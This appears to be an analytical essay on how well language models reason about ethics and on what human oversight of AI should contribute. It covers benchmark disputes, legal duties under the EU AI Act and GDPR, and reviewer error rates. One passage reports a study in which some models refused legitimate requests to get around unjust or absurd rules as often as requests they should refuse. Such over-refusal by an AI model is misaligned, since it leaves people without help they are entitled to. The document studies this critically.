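Language models get their most favourable results when people are asked to judge their moral advice. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reports that Dillion and colleagues (2025) found a language model could rival an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. May told UAB Reporter that many ordinary people even prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* notes that the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah writes the column, so the standard of comparison is high.

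*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), by Aharoni and colleagues, reports an earlier experiment that compared a model's moral evaluations with those of ordinary people. Participants could tell which evaluations were the model's, yet rated them as better. The difference in ratings was larger for acts that directly harmed someone than for breaches of social convention. Aharoni and colleagues suspected that the task was too simple, and suggested repeating it with human answers from graduate students or lecturers in philosophy.

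These ratings measure *perceived* expertise, which depends on the raters as well as the advice. Seth Lazar, the philosopher who wrote the 2026 paper with Menghang Zhu, doubts that people's preference between two answers shows much. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he points out that length and style often influence such preferences. Raters are also unlikely to notice a consideration that both answers leave out.

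The high ratings show that people are willing to take a model's moral advice, which makes it more important to find out how good that advice is.

### Finding what matters in a messy case

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that the vast majority used scenarios that highlight the morally relevant features. A doctor reading a patient's file has to find those features herself. The patient's written refusal of ventilation may be on page 40, between a blood count and a note about diet.

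In 2025, Kilov, Hendy, Yanik Guyot and colleagues compared the moral reasoning of six leading language models with that of non-experts and professional philosophers. The five tasks were identifying the morally relevant features of a scenario, weighting them, connecting them to moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgement and recognising when information is missing. The models generally did better than the non-experts on standard scenarios, but several did significantly worse than people when the researchers hid the relevant features among irrelevant details.

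Lazar, who took part in the study, now considers its twelve cases far too few. He and his colleagues have since generated over 4,000 cases and kept 1,000 that passed quality checks. They asked models to list the morally relevant features of each case, then added irrelevant details or an unrelated chat transcript and asked again. The two lists largely agreed, so the distractions did not seem to keep the models from identifying the relevant features. A very small model with half a billion parameters failed badly, which suggests that the test can detect at least gross incompetence.

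However, the follow-up compares each model with itself, so if a model overlooks a patient's refusal in both the clean and the cluttered version, its lists still agree. Lazar concedes that the test may be too easy to separate good models from very good ones. He has also argued that anyone who has reduced a real situation to under 500 words has already done most of the work of noticing what matters.

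Other researchers have found that irrelevant material does affect models' verdicts. According to Zhu and Lazar's summary, Shaw and colleagues (2026) showed that incidental emotional context can shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in scenarios with little ambiguity. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) reported that models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decisions, so using a model to correct human bias could make the bias worse.

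These findings are compatible with Lazar's because his follow-up measured which features models list, while Shaw and colleagues measured what models conclude. A model could list the same four considerations about the ventilated patient each time and still change its recommendation because the file mentions a nurse crying about her divorce.

### Stated reasons and chosen actions

A model's stated reasons may have little to do with its choices if its verdicts can change while the considerations it lists stay the same. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for such mismatches by giving 13 models six well-known dilemmas, including the trolley problem and one about whether a doctor should tell a patient the truth. They used three styles of prompt and collected over 600 answers.

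A judging model then classified the reasoning in each answer by the six stages of Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. People at stage 1 reason about avoiding punishment, those at stage 4 about following rules, and those at stages 5 and 6 about abstract principles such as universal rights. The judging model placed 86% of the models' answers at stages 5 and 6. In the human figures Kasat and colleagues used for comparison, about half of people reason at stage 4 and a fifth at stages 5 and 6.

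For most models, the stated reasons broadly matched the chosen actions. The association was 0.61 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). But some models consistently gave principled justifications for actions that Kasat and colleagues considered more typical of stages 3 and 4. The gap between reasons and actions was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two large models trained for reasoning. Kasat and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences teaches models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

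The mismatch is hard to interpret because Kohlberg classified people by their reasons and thought that people at the same stage could choose opposite actions. In one of the six dilemmas, Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug he can't afford. Someone might refuse to steal because the law forbids it or because of a principle about other people's rights. Refusing doesn't by itself indicate a stage, so a principled argument for refusing need not be incoherent. Kasat and colleagues also treat the models' nearly constant stage across dilemmas as a sign of rigidity, but a philosopher who always argued from principles would get the same result.

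Questioning a model about its reasons tests those reasons more directly. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) gave nine models 200 ambiguous dilemmas and asked each model critical questions suited to the type of argument it had used. A model that argued from consequences, for example, might be asked how likely those consequences were. Two of the nine, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, also graded the replies, including their own, and people settled the two graders' disagreements about failures.

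The models mostly defended their arguments well. They failed at least one criterion in 18% of the graded defences, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 accounted for about two-thirds of those failures. They contradicted or abandoned their original argument in only 2% of defences. Henselmans and colleagues conclude that the strongest version of the facsimile hypothesis, under which an imitation of reasoning collapses when someone challenges its steps, is wrong for these dilemmas. A more thorough imitation could still withstand such challenges, though, because the training data also contain the standard objections and the replies to them.

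They also compared the reasoning that eight of the models produced before each verdict with the justification they then gave the reader. All eight switched to a different type of argument in at least a fifth of the dilemmas, most often to arguments from consequences. A hospital that read only the justifications might overestimate how much weight outcomes had in a model's earlier reasoning.

### The MoReBench dispute

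In 2025, Chiu and colleagues asked philosophers what a good moral analysis should contain. Their benchmark, MoReBench, has 1,000 cases, each with a *rubric*, a list of criteria for grading an answer. In *MoReBench*, Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) present the benchmark as a test of how models reason, unlike tests that mainly check outcomes.

A rubric has between 10 and 30 criteria, weighted by importance, and the language model GPT-OSS-120B decides whether an answer meets each one. Suppose a shortened rubric for the ventilator case had three criteria: discussing the patient's written refusal (weight 3), asking whether the neurologists have seen the latest scan (weight 2) and considering whether to wait for the son (weight 1). An answer that covered the refusal and the son but not the scan would get 4 of 6 points, or 67%. Real rubrics also include negative weights for faults such as harmful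 advice.

Leading models scored between about 60% and 75%, which looked poor. Zhu and Lazar object that nobody knows what such a score means, because no person has done the same task. The philosophers only wrote the grading rubrics, and the models wrote open-ended analyses without seeing them. A good analysis follows a line of argument and need not mention every relevant point.

So Zhu and Lazar gave seven models the philosophers' task of writing rubrics, for 100 of the cases. They used GPT-OSS-120B to judge how many of the philosophers' points appeared in the models' rubrics. The table compares these results with the scores of the same models' free analyses.

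| Model | Philosophers' points captured by the model's rubric | Score of its free analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models can identify morally relevant facts and turn them into moral considerations, but that the free analyses had not elicited this ability. The table supports this conclusion and makes the low MoReBench scores seem like weaker evidence against the models.

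The bottom four rows make it hard to conclude much more. LLaMA 3.2 3B has only about three billion parameters, yet its rubrics captured almost as much as those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and those of LLaMA 3.1 8B captured more. The three large models lead the four small ones by an average of 15 points in the free analyses but only 3 in the rubrics, so writing a rubric hardly tests whatever makes the large models' analyses better.

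One likely explanation is that the rubric score rewards listing. It measures recall, like the share of the safety panel's causes that a model found in the radiation study, but there is no matching measure of precision, so a model loses no points for adding ten trivial criteria. Weighing considerations, however, requires distinguishing the important ones from the trivial ones. Zhu and Lazar themselves say that moral reasoning isn't a matter of listing as many considerations as possible.

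The judging model also had different instructions for the two columns. For the free analyses, it checked whether the answer met each criterion as written, and for the rubrics, whether the same underlying moral point appeared, which is easier to satisfy if a criterion demands more than mentioning the point. Some of the rise from about 70% to almost 90% may therefore come from the change of standard. If the judging model also accepts loose matches as the same point, that could help explain why the small models did so well.

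Zhu and Lazar next looked for considerations that appeared in only one of the two rubrics. They chose 100 cases where the philosophers' rubrics seemed to have the most points of their own, and compared those rubrics with ones from 11 models. Even in these cases, they counted 5,748 points that only a model had included and 2,542 that only a philosopher had.

But almost 60% of the models' extra points were about how to reason in general. They concerned practical wisdom and framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or being humble about what one knows. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some people would not count such advice as moral considerations. Without these two categories, the ratio falls to about 1.4. Philosophers more often included general duties and the particular consequences of a case, such as damage to someone's career.

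Finally, Zhu and Lazar argue that the philosophers' criteria were often too demanding. Some required an answer to make a point "honestly", or to make it and explain how it affected the overall reasoning. Under MoReBench's own instructions, a criterion should describe what most good answers would include, without depending on one line of argument. GPT-5.4 flagged 44% of the 11,450 criteria as breaking this rule and proposed new wording, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. With the revised rubrics, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

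Scores could be higher under the revised rubrics because they are fairer or because they are easier. If the revision removed requirements to explain how a consideration affects the conclusion, the benchmark now tests less of a model's ability to weigh considerations. The revised rubrics also separate models less. Gemma 3 4B, which has four billion parameters, scored 89.0%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 and slightly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

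Zhu and Lazar say their results support the view that models can weigh conflicting considerations. They grant that rubrics cannot show whether a recommendation follows logically from the analysis, and that a model might do well on these cases but still fail in messier ones. Free analyses of the same cases written by people would help to show what a score of 70% means. A rubric for each case from a second philosopher would help to interpret the 89% figure, because two philosophers might agree with each other no more than that.

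### Testing whether models weigh

Anyone who weighs wrongs against one another should be able to rank them. Suppose a nurse thinks hiding an error is worse than breaking a confidence, and breaking a confidence is worse than ignoring a patient's refusal. If she also says ignoring a refusal is worse than hiding an error, no ranking fits her three answers. Judgements that avoid such cycles are *transitive*.

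Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models for transitivity. They asked each model which of two acts was worse, covering all 21 pairs of seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. They repeated this at six levels of severity and with the two acts in either order, which gave 60 complete sets of answers across the five models. They recorded the probability each model gave to "1" and "2" as its next token instead of sampling answers.

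In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the seven wrongs fitted every answer when the more likely option counted as the model's choice. That is far better than chance, as random answers would fit a ranking in about one set in 400 (7!/2²¹). Only eight sets fitted a ranking when the model also had to give every choice a probability of at least 90%. Reversing the order of the two acts changed the ranking, or the pattern of circular preferences where there was no ranking, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Grok once moved physical harm from the worst wrong to the second least bad.

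Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's answers across severity levels and orders, which hid most of this variation. Four of the five models then seemed to have clear and very similar rankings, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. Most people in an earlier study also put physical harm first and disloyalty last. Yet for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's individual sets of answers. A benchmark that reports only averages can therefore make a model look more principled than it is in any single conversation.

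Wasson and colleagues had to switch off the models' step-by-step reasoning to read the probabilities, so models that reason first might do better. The order of the options also affects people's moral judgements, and the study did not measure whether it affects people less than it affects the models.

In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested models in three scenarios where they had to act. In one, a customer-support agent decides whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly woman who has already declined one because of her budget. The researchers wrote five wordings of each scenario with the same morally relevant facts, and ran each version 100 times on nine models.

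Changes in wording alone shifted how often a model took a given action by as much as 99 percentage points. For eight of the nine models, the shift exceeded 50 points in at least one scenario. Repeated runs of the same wording tended to agree much more closely than runs of different wordings, so testing only one wording would have given a precise but misleading result.

The models also responded to relevant facts. As the extra cost rose from an insignificant fee to half the woman's monthly pension, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from recommending the plan in 96% of runs to 2%. In most combinations of model and scenario, higher stakes moved the choices steadily in one direction or left them about the same. But the wording can affect the choices as much as the relevant facts do. The study used only three scripted scenarios and no human participants, so it can't show how often this happens in ordinary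 use, or whether people would be less affected by wording.

Professionals sometimes have to decide whether a rule deserves to be followed, and Lazar describes a further weakness of language models in making this judgement. He and his colleagues asked models to help people get around unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules, and compared the responses with those to requests that a model should refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds of request at nearly the same high rate, while Grok was willing to help with many of both. Claude and Gemini distinguished between the two better. Lazar attributes the weakness to the models' later training rather than a lack of ability.

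### A list to check, a verdict to test

Newer models have replaced most of those in these studies, so some of the weaknesses may already have shrunk. For now, there is better evidence that models can find relevant considerations than that they can weigh them. A hospital ethics committee can therefore use a model to look for points it has missed. Suppose the committee has discussed the ventilated patient for an hour, and the model then suggests twelve points. The committee has already covered nine, and two are irrelevant. The last, which nobody had wanted to bring up, is whether the shortage of intensive-care beds has influenced the doctors' sense of urgency.

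Imitation is a serious problem when testing a model's competence. It hardly matters when the model's output only reminds a committee of points to consider, since the committee can judge for itself whether each point is relevant. The two irrelevant points took up a minute of the committee's time.

A verdict needs more support, because the committee can't check it in the same way. The doctor in the earlier calculation multiplied her odds by 9 on the assumption that the program was right 90% of the time. Before giving a verdict that much weight, she can describe the case again in different words and with the options in the opposite order. If the program changes its recommendation, at least one of its two answers is wrong, and she has no reason to move towards either. If it gives the same answer both times, it has passed only a minimal test, because a program can be consistently wrong.

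She can also change a fact that ought to matter, for instance by adding that the patient now squeezes her hand when asked. If the recommendation and its reasons do not change, she has learned that a fact she considers important did not affect the program's output.

Even the best list in Zhu and Lazar's comparison left out about a tenth, by weight, of what the philosophers included. The points that only philosophers raised were more often about careers, institutions and relationships than the points that only models raised. The committee should therefore consider for itself how withdrawing treatment before the son arrives would affect the family and the nurses who would have to explain it to him.

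## What human oversight is required to add

*Human oversight* is an arrangement in which a person can understand, question, override or stop an AI system's output. An ethics committee exercises it when it reviews a model's list of considerations and then decides for itself. Laws and professional codes increasingly require human oversight, but they often don't specify what the person should contribute.

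### Four contributions

Suppose a program estimates that an 80-year-old patient has a 6% risk of returning to hospital and recommends sending her home on Friday. A nurse reviewing the recommendation could add any of the following.

- *Facts the system lacks*: The patient's husband, who looks after her, broke his hip this morning.
- *Causal checking*: Patients like her rarely came back last year because a nurse visited them at home every day. The visits ended in June, so the 6% describes care that she won't get.
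- *Value judgement*: The patient would rather risk a fall than spend another weekend in hospital, and someone has to decide how much weight that deserves.
- *Accountability*: If she falls on Sunday, someone has to explain the decision to her family, put right what can be put right and accept any penalty.

New facts, causal checks and value judgements can all change which decision is best, and better software reduces the need for a nurse to supply them. For example, the hospital could record who looks after each patient, estimate the risk of going home without visits, and ask patients on admission which risks they accept. As the software improves, the nurse has less to correct and is more likely to override a correct recommendation.

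Greater accuracy doesn't remove the need for accountability. Suppose nurses deciding alone send 60 of every 1,000 patients home too early, and the program sends only 20. The hospital still owes those 20 an explanation and perhaps compensation. It also owes reasons to a patient kept against her wishes, even if keeping her was correct. The program can generate an explanation, but it can't pay compensation or lose a professional licence.

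Accountability requires a person or organisation to answer for each decision, but this is possible without a human reviewing every output or taking part in the decision. Lifts run without attendants, and their owners and manufacturers answer for accidents. A hospital could likewise let the program decide, and the hospital would answer for any mistakes as an organisation.

### The responsibility gap

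People can fairly be blamed for an outcome only if they had some control over it. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that learning machines can leave nobody with enough control to be held responsible. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from the manual what the machine will do, so she has control over the results and is responsible for them. Similarly, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is.

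A learning machine has no manual of this kind. Nobody can tell what a neural network has learned by reading its parameters, and a system that keeps learning in use changes after the manufacturer hands it over. Its behaviour then depends partly on experiences that neither the manufacturer nor the operator chose.

One example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without a senior pathologist. Its programmers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. If the program tells a healthy woman she has cancer, no doctor has made a mistake, and the programmers deliberately chose the less dangerous kind of error. A pathologist could solve the problem by checking every result, but Matthias points out that the clinics need the program because they have no pathologist.

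The argument is strongest for machines that learn by trial and error while people use them, since such machines have to make mistakes to improve. It is weaker for the readmission score in the first section, whose parameters stay fixed, so the hospital can test it thoroughly before using it. Language models fall somewhere in between because, even if their parameters don't change, nobody can work out from them how the model will respond to a new case.

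A hospital can know how often a program errs even if it can't predict each error. Matthias doesn't accept this as an answer because a statistical fact doesn't guarantee that the machine won't err. He is right that a 3% rate of false alarms doesn't identify anyone at fault for a particular one. But a hospital that knows the rate and uses the program has chosen to expose all its patients to that risk, and it can be responsible for this choice even if it didn't foresee which patients would suffer.

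Medsker and Virmani (2026) develop this reply for AI agents in *The accountability vacuum*. If an agent deletes a company's live database, people designed its training, gave it permission to delete things and approved its use. In their view, blaming the system's "autonomous" nature distracts attention from those decisions. They concede that no single person controls the whole chain. However, difficulty in dividing responsibility among several people does not mean that nobody is responsible.

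### Assigning responsibility in advance

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that people can have *meaningful human control* over a system without directing each of its actions. Under their proposal, the system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people concerned. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands its capabilities and recognises their own responsibility for what it does.

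A health authority that brought the cancer program to village clinics could meet the second condition by deciding what rate of false alarms is acceptable, requiring another biopsy before surgery, appointing a doctor to explain each result and setting aside money for people harmed by false alarms. A wrongly diagnosed woman would then know whom to ask for an explanation and compensation. She might still find nobody to blame, because everyone had done what they agreed to do. Societies already accept that nobody is to blame for many accidents, and they spread the cost through taxes and insurance.

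However, appointing a responsible person can be unjust if that person gains no control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest operator in an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with.

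Smith, Ives and colleagues (2026), in *How to guide and regulate for health and social care professionals*, see the same danger in British health care. They describe a "perfect storm" in which employers require or encourage AI use, and professionals have too little power to challenge it but keep all the responsibility for the decision. Participants in the workshop behind the report worried that employers would use the time AI saves to schedule more patients, leaving no time to check its output.

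There is some evidence that overseers notice when their control is only nominal. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal connection between themselves and the crash, than those who had one. These are self-reports, and an investigator who sees only an overseer's name on the approval might judge overseers more harshly than they judge themselves.

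### European and Californian law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is about "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and AI in certain medical devices. Oversight of these systems has to aim at preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Companies that provide them must enable overseers, as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances, to:

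- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to detect anomalies
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence speaks against it
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) criticises the list in Article 14 for mixing very specific items, such as a stop button, with vague ones, such as understanding the system's limits. It also notes that the list doesn't mention the system's inputs. Our discharge nurse can interpret a 6% risk correctly and still not know whether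 the program took the husband into account.

Article 14 comes closer to requiring value judgement than any of the other three contributions, since an overseer can hardly protect fundamental rights without it. The article enables her to act on missing facts but doesn't require her to look for them, and it doesn't mention causes. It also doesn't specify who is accountable for a harmful decision.

These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Medsker and Virmani see the delay as part of a retreat from accountability, along with the withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made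 it easier for victims to claim compensation.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but even then she can demand human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision. Her view may include facts the system lacks, and if she contests the decision, someone has to defend it.

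In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payment obligations. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number, while the lender had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. If only the lender's refusal had counted as the decision, the applicant would have had little protection, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have been the one deciding.

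Whether a score supports a decision or makes it can depend on what its recipients do with it, even if the software stays the same. When the doctor from the first section signs two hundred recommendations a day without opening a record, the score may be making the decisions. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require oversight to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

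In September 2026, California banned employers from relying on AI alone to decide whether to fire someone. The word "alone" raises the same problem as "solely" in the GDPR, because a manager who approves every recommended dismissal has taken part in each decision but may have contributed nothing to it.

### Medicine, law and drug manufacturing

Professional documents tend to describe the human's task in more detail than general laws do, though not all of them are binding. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) summarises a commentary on doctors' accountability that the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026. The report by Smith and colleagues describes a workshop held by the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the regulators of British health professionals. The American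 Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512 for lawyers in July 2024. The July 2025 draft of Annex 22 to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice is written for drug manufacturers, and PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, also published it.

The table compares what each document expects of the person who uses AI.

| Document | Missing facts | Causal checking | Value judgement | Accountability |
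|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsons and Rodman | the patient's circumstances | whether trial results fit this patient | which risks to accept | the doctor |
| Smith and colleagues | a plausibility check | undefined | shared with the patient | shared, in undefined proportions |
| Opinion 512 | verification, to an undefined degree | undefined | professional judgement | the lawyer |
| Draft Annex 22, non-critical uses | suitability for the intended use | undefined | undefined | qualified staff |

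Parsons and Rodman expect AI to take over more and more of diagnosis, but argue that choosing a treatment is different because it has no single correct answer. Trials and guidelines mostly reflect the populations studied, and a patient may have several illnesses or different goals. A doctor who departs from the standard treatment for such reasons may be right, but has to answer for it. Parsons and Rodman define the doctor's lasting role as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision that follows".

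They also reject the idea that a hospital could answer for a program that nobody reviews. In their view, a clinician owns a decision only if she still reasons about it and has a stake in the outcome. They argue that people weigh options differently when they must answer for the result, and that a doctor who expects to see the patient again considers which choice will preserve the relationship if things go badly. On this view, accountability is a way to improve decisions as well as to respond to bad ones.

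Accountability can also make people worse at oversight. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who have to write a report whenever they override a system may leave its output alone, even when they think it is wrong. A doctor might follow a program's recommendation because that would be easier to defend in court. UVA Research News' summary leaves open how much reasoning is enough for real ownership and how doctors should share responsibility with hospitals and developers.

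The British workshop focused on this last problem. Its 38 participants included 17 users of health and social care services and 16 people from regulators. Professionals who use AI were not represented because they had separate events. Participants named eight groups that might be responsible for harm, from students' supervisors to developers. They agreed that regulators should help clarify who is responsible, but did not find a clear way to decide this. Smith and colleagues expect that settling the question will take legislation or court cases.

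In the meantime, Smith and colleagues suggest that regulators could specify what careful use involves. A professional might have to make sure a tool is approved for the purpose, follow the guidance on using it, check that its output looks plausible and report errors. The plausibility check is a modest safeguard, since fabricated details in an incident analysis can also look plausible. One participant said people need to be better than the AI to know whether it is correct. That is true of some errors, but a nurse doesn't have to predict readmissions better than the program to know that the patient's husband is in surgery.

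Another participant thought it unfair to expect individual professionals to deal with *drift*, meaning changes in the world after a system is trained. For example, a transcription tool might not recognise the name of a new drug. The end of the home visits is another example, and a nurse on the ward may not have heard about it. It makes sense for the hospital to look for such changes and tell the people who use the score. Organisations can also take on value judgements that would otherwise fall to individuals. Psychiatric Times (2026) reports that the American College of Physicians wants diverse teams, including patients, to help make decisions about fairness and oversight.

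Opinion 512 is clearer that a lawyer remains fully responsible for work done with generative AI. She may not rely on the tool alone for tasks that require professional judgement, such as advising a client. She must have a reasonable understanding of its capabilities and limits, and she must verify its output. How thoroughly she has to verify it depends on the tool and the task, so a lawyer who checks every citation but only skims the argument can't be sure she has done enough.

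In drug manufacturing, PIC/S's draft Annex 22 rules out generative AI and language models for "critical" applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, even with human oversight. In other applications, qualified and trained staff must always ensure that the output is suitable for its purpose. If a company has tested a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, it must monitor that person's training and performance as it would for any manual process.

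The draft covers only models with *deterministic* output, meaning the same inputs always produce the same output. The readmission score qualifies even though it is a probability, because its formula always returns the same number for the same patient data. Determinism makes a model easier to test and its mistakes easier to reproduce, but a deterministic model can still be wrong and could, for example, reject the same good batch of medicine every time.

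The exclusion of language models may not last. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) reports that responses to its 2025 consultation suggested support for allowing them in medicines manufacturing, and it held a workshop on the subject in summer 2026. The final text is expected in early 2027, according to minutes from June (EMA, 2026). If it allows language models in critical uses, it will have to define much more precisely what the human reviewer contributes.

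### Conditions for effective oversight

Requiring someone to contribute facts or judgement achieves little if she isn't in a position to do so. Sterz and colleagues assume that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and propose four conditions an overseer must meet to be effective.

- *Causal power*: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives her only what they call a pseudo-option, and so does an objection that nobody reads.
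- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation, including which risks exist and what would reduce them.
- *Self-control*: she can decide on any of the available actions and carry it out. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that nobody could stay attentive.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risks, while giving proper weight to other interests.

According to Sterz and colleagues, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. They therefore sum up effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A nurse who deliberately ignores a danger she could have prevented is responsible but ineffective. A nurse who could not have known about the danger is not morally responsible for failing to prevent it, so blaming her would make her a moral crumple zone. Sterz and colleagues caution that legal definitions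 of responsibility vary and may differ from theirs.

Article 14 of the AI Act covers much of this, but Sterz and colleagues find little in it about intentions. Intentions matter in practice because an overseer often has other duties. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who has to prevent unfairness in hiring and also invite only the best candidates to interview. Her duties conflict if the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people the software ranked lower. The discharge nurse has a similar conflict if her ward manager judges her by how many beds she frees. Employers can also encourage good intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends making oversight motivating and satisfying, but acknowledges that this won't stop someone who means harm.

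Sterz and colleagues deliberately let the context determine how much power or knowledge their conditions require, and they don't try to specify the amount for a given context. A hospital therefore has to test whether a particular nurse knows enough to catch the program's errors. The conditions do still help identify why an arrangement can't work.

A doctor who signs 200 recommendations a day can refuse any of them, but in an eight-hour day she has only 2.4 minutes for each. That is rarely enough to read a record, so she lacks epistemic access. If a proper review takes ten minutes, she can do 48 a day, and the hospital needs more than four doctors for the same work. More training or a warning about automation bias would not give her more time.

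The hospital could instead have software select which recommendations she sees. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which a program produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set has only one answer, the program acts on it. Otherwise, a person chooses. If the program decided 150 of the two hundred cases, the doctor would have almost ten minutes for each of the other 50. But the 95% is an average over all cases, so the program could be wrong more than 5% of the time in the 150 it decides alone. The hospital would have to check a sample of those 150 and take responsibility for the rest, which no doctor would have seen.

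## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

A nurse who reviews the discharge program's recommendations can correct its errors, but she can also overrule it when it is right. If the program is wrong about 50 of every 1,000 patients, the number of errors left after her review depends on how many of those 50 she corrects and how many of the other 950 she overrules.

| Wrong recommendations she corrects | Correct recommendations she overrules | Errors she misses | Errors she adds | Total |
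|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| 40% | 4% | 30 | 38 | 68 |
| 80% | 1% | 10 | 9.5 | 19.5 |

If a reviewer corrects 40% of the errors and overrules 2% of the correct recommendations, her review prevents a net total of one error. If she overrules 4% of the correct recommendations, approving everything unread would result in fewer errors.

To put this generally, let e be the program's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrules. Among N cases,

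errors after review = N × [e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w]

Without review there would be N × e errors, so review reduces the number only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × w. Rearranged, the condition is

c / w > (1 − e) / e

For the discharge program, the right-hand side is 0.95/0.05, or 19, so the nurse's catch rate must be more than 19 times her rate of wrong overrides. If developers reduce the program's errors to 10 per 1,000, the required ratio rises to 99. A nurse who still corrected 40% of errors and overruled 2% of correct recommendations would then end up with about 26 errors per 1,000, compared with 10 for the program alone.

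The formula assumes that the nurse reviews every case, that whenever she rejects a wrong recommendation she chooses the right one, and that her two rates stay the same. It also counts all errors equally. Suppose the 20 errors she corrects are premature discharges, the 38 she adds are unnecessary nights in hospital, and a premature discharge is nine times as bad. She then prevents 180 units of harm and causes 38, so her review is worthwhile even though errors rise from 50 to 68.

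In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw a program's answer and could then change their diagnosis. Over all 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 of their own initial errors and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses, so the program helped them far more often than it harmed them. Their first diagnosis differed from the program's in 499 assessments. They rejected the program's answer in 104 of these, and were right in only about a third of the 104.

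Reviewers are also less likely to catch a program's error in a case they would have got wrong themselves. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the program was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. The pathologist's diagnosis matched the program's wrong answer in 93 of the 120. But in 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the program, so the program misled pathologists in only 12.

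### Experiments with people and AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. To compare results on different scales, they used Hedges' g, which divides a difference in average performance by the standard deviation. The combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.23).

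The average combines differing results. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that combinations of people and AI lost performance in decision tasks but gained it when creating content. When people were better than the AI, the combination tended to outperform either alone. Studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall gain or loss.

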